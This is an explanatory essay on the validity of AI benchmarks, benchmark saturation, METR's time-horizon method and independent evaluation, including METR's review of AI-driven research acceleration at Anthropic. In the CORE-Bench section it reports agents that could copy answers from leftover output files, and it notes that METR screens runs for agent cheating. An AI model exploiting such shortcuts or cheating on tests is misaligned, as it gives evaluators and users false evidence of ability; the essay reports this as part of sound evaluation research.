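A test has content validity if its tasks cover the important parts of the ability it measures. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, seems to fall short of this. Its leading systems score above 90 on reasoning over company documents, but scores are far lower on another benchmark, which uses real document collections. The likely explanation, according to *IBIB*, is that its document packets are synthetic, run to thirty pages rather than tens of thousands, and always contain the deciding evidence. The systems therefore never have to handle missing evidence or find evidence in a huge archive.

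Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath and MATH, an older mathematics benchmark. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

That agreement means little if scores on MATH track scores on a history quiz just as closely. Discriminant validity requires a test to correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability, and many AI benchmarks may lack it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, correlated as strongly as rankings on tests of the same capability. In some cases, a shared score format or task structure made two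 benchmarks' rankings more similar than a shared subject did.

Criterion validity is how well a test's scores agree with some outcome outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether tests of common sense predict which models do best on other language tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top threes had little overlap. Some of the models date from 2022, so the size of the effect may be different today. But anyone who chose among these models by common-sense score could easily have chosen a poor one for the other tasks.

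Difficulty matters to these checks mainly because scores on a saturated test vary too little to correlate with anything else. A harder replacement restores the variation, so researchers can test convergent, discriminant and criterion validity again, but they still have to run those tests.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark makers do little of this work, according to the largest review so far, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark.

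One reviewer recorded how each paper defined the phenomenon it set out to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and how it supported its claims. A second reviewer converted these records into standard categories.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | About 41% |
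| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The coding involved much judgement. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and stops before Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3. It shows what was normal among academic benchmark makers, but the makers of prominent replacements may have been more or less careful.

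Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers, none of which is to make the questions harder. They recommend defining the phenomenon, measuring it and nothing else, choosing representative tasks, acknowledging the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing errors, and justifying the benchmark's validity.

About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model may lose marks for bad formatting even when it knows the answer. Testing formatting separately would show how often that happens. On sampling, Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder arithmetic. Error analysis can also provide evidence of validity. A reasoning test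 is probably measuring reasoning if models fail it because they reason badly, but it is partly measuring something else if they fail because they misread the instructions.

The review applies its own checklist to the GSM8K benchmark and finds it generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. The main interpretive risk it identifies is treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

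### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure construct validity statistically, using a tool from psychology called a latent factor model. It treats a model's scores on many tests as the visible results of a few hidden abilities:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of scores, *f* is the list of hidden abilities, or factors, and *e* is the error specific to each test. *L* is a table of how strongly each test depends on each factor. Two tests that measure mathematical skill should have large entries in *L* for the same factor (convergent validity), and a history quiz should have a small entry for that factor (discriminant validity).

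Kearns analysed leaderboard scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary latent factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in data from the same leaderboard and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is a proxy for model size, because bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Size explained slightly under half of the variation in the factor, which fits that view but doesn't rule out others.

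In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size can influence its abilities, which in turn can influence its scores. It also replaces straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, since scores can't rise past 100%. Using this approach, Kearns found three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The smallest was strongest on tasks that require keeping track of changes over many steps, and it appeared mostly in the largest models.

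The case against the general factor is weaker than the thesis suggests. When Kearns used the S-shaped relationship but left size out, the analysis produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change in curve shape, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The structured model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

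The approach still suggests a better use for a new benchmark than treating its score as decisive. Researchers can add it to a large collection and see which existing benchmarks it agrees with. This won't always produce a clear answer, since different checks of validity can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks for the leading models.

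### Saturation as evidence

*Measuring the Ruler* (Schmon, 2026) argues that validity belongs to the pairing of a benchmark with a system, rather than to the benchmark alone. The same test can support different conclusions about two systems if their developers optimised them differently. For example, two models could both score 95% on a set of short programming exercises. The exercises might be a fair test of a model that has seen few of them, but a poor test of one trained on thousands of close variants.

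On this view, saturation is evidence about the pairing of a benchmark with the models it tests, and researchers should find out why scores reached the ceiling. A replacement benchmark may be valid for this year's models but not for next year's, even if its questions stay the same. Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating their assumptions about the systems under test. Filling one in honestly would be hard for closed models, because outsiders rarely know what their developers trained them on.

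CORE-Bench is the best worked example of finding out why a test saturated. Its hardest level requires an agent to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. After Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 95%, the benchmark's maintainers announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then went through the agents' logs instead of retiring the test. They found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answers and tasks that were impossible to solve. They also found that 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts. In some, an agent could read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run, without reproducing anything. These faults had been hard to see before because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

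If only capable agents expose certain faults, a harder benchmark is difficult to get right before release, because a test that every current model fails may contain many faults that nobody can yet see. Its early low scores would be its least reliable.

But scores stayed high after the repairs. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. The team also built a set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had left out, such as physics, engineering and economics. Two of the 12 agent configurations tested on it scored 100%, and none scored below 84.2%. With only 19 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Even so, the new tasks strengthened the claim that agents can do this kind of work, though they were not obviously harder than the old ones.

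The repaired benchmark could also still distinguish agents by measures other than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% score of GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting, at about 60% lower cost. GPT-5.4 on its medium setting scored 94.9% with one harness and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents were also very bad at judging their own work. Across repeated runs, they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence identified failures no better than chance.

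Finally, Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. They took 2.11 times as long without one, which is probably an underestimate because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit. The sample is small and the participants were running the study themselves, but accuracy on a harder version of CORE-Bench wouldn't have shown whether an agent helps people.

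Logs can also help predict how models will do on harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gave AI judges pairs of transcripts in which two models had correctly solved the same kind of easy problem, and used the judgements to estimate each model's ability on problems that weren't saturated. The error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average older one. This baseline is weak, and in mathematics and science the judges failed to beat it in four of ten test periods. They also underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked differently from the older reference models. Predictions from transcripts may therefore be least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is often when people most want them.

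### Whether a new test can at least show who is ahead

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (2026), Paul separates two claims that people often conflate when they report 95% on a benchmark. To rank methods, a test must be reliable, meaning that it would give much the same order with slightly different questions. To show a capability, it must also be valid, meaning that success on it extends to other kinds of questions.

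Paul predicts that rewording questions will leave model rankings intact, while changing their structure will make scores collapse. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched, was above 0.9. Ignoring ties, this means that more than 95% of pairs kept their order. Scores fell on successor benchmarks with a new structure, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a later test of software repair. The rankings on the two software tests stayed the same.

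The ARC-AGI figures show that doing well on the puzzles didn't carry over to the games. They are weaker evidence that the models couldn't learn, since later models scored close to 100% on the games once the harness let them keep their reasoning. Few people would call the 16-point drop on the software tests a collapse. Paul's prediction would be more convincing if there were a way to tell beforehand which changes count as structural. Otherwise, people may be tempted to decide afterwards, based on how far the scores fell.

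Paul also reports that two models with perfect scores differed about 40-fold in sensitivity to paraphrasing. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models generally become more consistent on a task as they approach saturation on it. Both findings can be true because a general tendency allows exceptions. A near-perfect score is a reason to expect consistency, but anyone relying on a particular model should check by rewording some questions.

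The idea that rankings are more stable than scores has a longer history. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science. His best evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images, matching ImageNet only in size, and trained the main systems of that era on it from scratch. The systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but accuracy figures didn't carry over even between similar datasets.

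This is a good but limited reply to the validity objection. If one system keeps beating another on very different tests, people may be able to settle which is better without knowing exactly what each test measures. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

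Hardt, however, says that the old stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. The image systems had all trained on the same data, while each language model trains on its developer's own mix, so one may have been better prepared for a given test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. The average tau between benchmarks was only 0.51, meaning that roughly a quarter of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to another. Even among the mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.56.

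Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.74, and to 0.82 in mathematics, which suggests that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement. The models all had fewer than 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were old multiple-choice ones, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems, which outsiders usually can't retrain. A new type of task might also even out preparation for a while, if no developer has had a chance to train for it.

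After the extra training, benchmarks in different subjects agreed almost as well as benchmarks in the same subject. That agreement is useful for comparing models overall, but it means the benchmarks lack discriminant validity. Getting the top score on a new reasoning test would be evidence that a model is generally stronger, but it wouldn't show that the model's advantage is specific to reasoning.

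Results for agents are mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a planning contest in which teams' rankings on public tasks correlated with their rankings on private ones, although average scores fell by 11.3 points. It also cites a comparison of six varied agent benchmarks whose rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the lower end of that range, a new benchmark could easily have a different leader even if both rankings were correct.

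### Whether the objection rules out all testing

The validity objection can be taken too far. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review of 445 benchmarks and concludes that a systematic lack of "(evidence for) construct validity" makes many of them largely useless and misleading. The bracketed words matter because nearly half of the papers presented no evidence that their benchmark was valid, which does not show that the benchmark was invalid. Rejecting benchmarks for lacking such evidence would also mean rejecting most school exams.

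*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent's score of 82% doesn't mean it has 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has worked out how to convert one into the other. The paper holds that the score still has some value, and advises evaluators to state plainly that they haven't assessed this conversion rather than assume it holds or invent a figure for it.

A critic should also say what else could have produced the score. It is easy to test whether an agent is copying the answer from an old output file, but hard to test whether a model is really reasoning. Once Nadgir and colleagues had found the shortcuts in CORE-Bench, they could remove them and see whether scores fell. If critics have named the plausible alternatives and testers have ruled them out, any remaining general doubt about validity should count for little.

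The objection matters more the further a claim goes beyond the tasks tested. It has little force against narrow claims about ability. If an agent reproduces the results of dozens of papers without access to shortcuts, it can reproduce the results of papers like those. The claim that the agent understands science needs much more support, and a harder set of papers would add only a little.

Harder benchmarks do best on claims about how models rank. Hardt's argument applies to these claims, and so does Paul's, provided that the models are about equally prepared and the claim is about general strength or tasks similar to those in the test.

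A harder benchmark can make disputes about inability claims worse, because it produces more low scores that people can misread as inability. GPT-5.4's 51.3% on CORE-Bench would have looked like a clear limitation to anyone who had tried only the harness that produced it. Stable rankings don't solve this problem, because the top-ranked model may still score far below what it could with better elicitation.

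Rankings don't settle claims about behaviour either. An assistant that deceives its users less often than another may still not be honest enough to deploy. Safety benchmarks for the same concept may also measure different things, since *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* often found only weak correlations between them.

Philosophers of science have proposed a way to support the broader claims. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a capability such as reasoning gets its meaning from a theory of how it relates to other capabilities and to performance on tests. Researchers would state those relations in advance and then check them. If the theory predicts that better reasoners are also better at spotting flawed arguments, and the results show otherwise, either the theory or one of the tests is wrong. A new benchmark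 could then test a specific prediction, but both sides would have to accept the theory behind it.

Even a sound theory of this kind might not be enough for a hospital to decide whether to use a model. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out, good evidence that a system has a capability doesn't by itself show that a benchmark result will hold in practice, where the tasks and conditions differ. Outside evaluators who run the developer's benchmark and get the same score have confirmed the score, but they still need a reason to think that the tasks resemble the work the hospital wants the model to do.

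## The case for independent evaluation, and its limits

Developers decide which benchmarks to report and how to run them, and they benefit when the scores look good. Some people therefore care more about who runs a test than about how hard it is, and favour independent evaluation, meaning testing or investigation of a system by a body other than its developer. The term covers rerunning public benchmarks, building private tests, and investigating inside a company, which differ greatly in cost and in the questions they can answer.

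### Rerunning public benchmarks

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run well-known benchmarks on new models and publish the scores. Neither has a model of its own to promote, and both can apply the same rules to every developer's models.

Independent evaluators' results sometimes differ sharply from the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later and found that it solved about 10%. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had exaggerated, because it had probably allowed the model more computing power and used a somewhat different set of problems, and the released model wasn't the one it had tested in December. But customers who expected the product to match the announcement would have been disappointed, and it took an outside test to show the difference.

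Readers can't tell from a gap like that whose figure is better, because outsiders may put less work into elicitation. OpenAI made essentially this complaint about the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. Rerunning a benchmark is a good way to check a ranking claim or catch an inflated score, but it doesn't correct any errors in the answer key.

### Private tests

Other evaluators write their own tasks and keep them secret. METR does this, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, and evaluators who know the tasks well can read a model's attempts to see whether it cheated.

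In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and found the best American model ahead on almost every one. CAISI is independent of the developers, but it is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. Readers who suspect bias can rerun the public tests but not the private ones.

Scores on secret tasks are also hard to interpret, because people who have never seen the tasks can't tell whether solving 60% of them is impressive. Evaluators can help by giving the same tasks to skilled people for comparison. METR goes further and uses the time people take to complete a task as its unit of measurement.

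### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. About four people usually attempt each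 task. But for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, rescore them where necessary, and check that the limit on how much text the agent could use was high enough.

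Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. Write *p* for the agent's chance of success and *t* for the length of the task. The formula is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *α* is higher for an agent that does better overall, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. METR fits *α* and *β* to the agent's results. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β* and the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

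Suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the log-odds fall from about 1.39 to −1.39. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, so *β* is about 0.69, which in this example means that each doubling of task length halves the odds. The log-odds reach zero after two doublings, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours.

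| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of half an hour, so the choice of success rate matters a great deal.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents typically complete the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

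### How the time horizon saturated

A time horizon has no maximum score, but measurements of it can still saturate because METR has a limited number of tasks. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once an agent succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which the agent's success rate would fall to 50%.

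A few task results can greatly change an agent's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of half-hour tasks and on 12 of 20 eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at 15 hours. If the agent had solved two more of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon would be about 46 hours. With two fewer, it would be eight hours.

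METR tried to address the problem early by enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed or revised tasks that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

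The new suite was nearly saturated within a month. On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. At the low end, the model could complete a day's work half the time. At the high end, it could complete more than two working weeks' work half the time. METR corrected an error in its analysis in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a blog post about forecasting, gives a later estimate of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

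Changing the tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the larger suite enough of an improvement to justify the change in estimates.

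### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR released results on much longer tasks and on more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The best horizon for a public model has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

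The original guess in the forecasting post was that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and the post treated the Opus 4.6 estimate as a sign that AI was moving faster than that. Nine months later, METR's best figure for a public model was 27 hours, close to the original guess. The two suites have different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the guess was right, but it shows how risky it is to revise a forecast because of one estimate from a nearly saturated test.

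Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

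One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a program can check answers quickly, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the CORE-Bench study, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed. METR's judges are well placed to decide whether a proposed evaluation would be useful to METR. How badly the models did depends partly on how many proposals from human colleagues the same judges would reject. Outsiders also can't rerun such tests as they could a scoring program, because the results rely on the opinions of a small group.

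The update settles a lot about software work that can be checked, but much less about whether AI could run a research programme, which involves choosing what to study as well as carrying out the experiments.

### Objections to the graph

METR's graph of time horizons is among the most widely shared in AI, and people often read more into it than METR intends. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. The human completion times behind the graph are closer to those of a freelancer or new employee than to those of someone who already knows the project. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR expects horizons on other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with people and pursuing goals that no program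 can score.

A longer horizon is also commonly misread as a proportional gain in ability. METR had found that the length of the tasks was doubling roughly every seven months, but in February Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good in that time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. If so, even an accurate graph can't show whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

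Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight-line relationship in METR's formula with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. This suggests that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out data better than the METR method they used as a baseline.

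Nguyen and Fithian's criticism is limited, though. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The uneven stretch mostly affects comparisons involving older models, since the best models' horizons passed 30 minutes long ago. The unevenness is still a reason to check whether the relationship holds for the much longer tasks in the new suite.

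The human times are uncertain too. METR's original method treats them as exact and ignores failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short if the few who succeed are quick. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, added these sources of error to the analysis. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because errors that affect all the horizons alike don't change how fast they grow.

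That reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the growth rate could be wrong as well. The evidence still supports the growth rate better than it supports any one model's horizon.

Naam (2026) raises a more practical objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. One projection for September gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours, apparently at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the benchmark, and that AI's ability to do it is growing much more slowly.

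This is a better argument against the projection than against METR's measurements. METR's 27-hour figure in November was a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons can be far shorter. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Some requests from real users may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. But METR agrees with him about the direction of the effect. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and also when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic tests.

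Nguyen and Fithian could improve on METR's estimates because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Most of the tasks are private, but outsiders can still see how each model did on each one and question the calculation. They get much less information when an evaluator investigates a company from the inside.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Testing public models can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because most of the evidence is inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an outside group to measure this.

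METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power and staff numbers. They didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

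Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. A composite index of many benchmarks gave a central estimate of 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

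METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considered this very uncertain. The cause is hard to isolate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one interviewed researcher described trying far more ideas now that AI could implement them quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same amount, since researchers may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

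Even with internal access, METR faced the weaknesses of benchmarks. The index consists of benchmark scores, many of the underlying tests are increasingly saturated, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. But the evaluators could compare the index with training records and ask researchers what the numbers meant, which people with only the public scores could not do.

METR could also check how Anthropic had described the evidence. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than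 "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its estimate, but it gave readers a firmer upper limit than the private report did.

In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

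### Who controls the evidence

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to remove from the published assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

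This is a reasonable concern. If AI is accelerating AI research, a detailed account of how could help competitors and make the race between them more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to explain which of them relied on hidden evidence. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

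Forecasters at the AI Futures Project acted on that judgment anyway, bringing their predictions forward within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They draw on METR's estimate of the speed-up and its guess about how much of it was due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that METR published only the part of its case that it had permission to make, and thinks the full case is stronger. He may be right, but readers cannot check whether it is stronger or weaker. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report.

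Three weeks before METR published the assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, office space and use of internal tools. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. On paper, these rules restrict redactions more than those for the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

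The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

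The acceleration assessment offers some support for both sides. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It openly criticised the redactions, although it noted that doing so could affect its future access. But Anthropic, unlike a bank under inspection, could cancel part of the assessment. Partway through, it dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

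It is harder to say which way any pressure would have pushed the result. A finding of rapid acceleration is alarming for safety, but it may have appealed to investors, and Anthropic went public two weeks after METR published. So the finding may sound unfavourable to the company, but that doesn't show it was independent.

Even a fully independent evaluator would be short of time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and by the summer of 2026 it had not published figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Longer tasks also require much more human work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The investigation at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question.

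Outsiders also have less practice with a new model than its developer, which makes it harder for them to draw out its full abilities. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly worse on the same tasks. Their time horizons changed little compared with the margins of error, but even an experienced evaluator's choice of testing software can lower a model's score.

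Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence is confidential, but a second evaluator could examine the same private records and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic already works with other outside evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, and could give one of them the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

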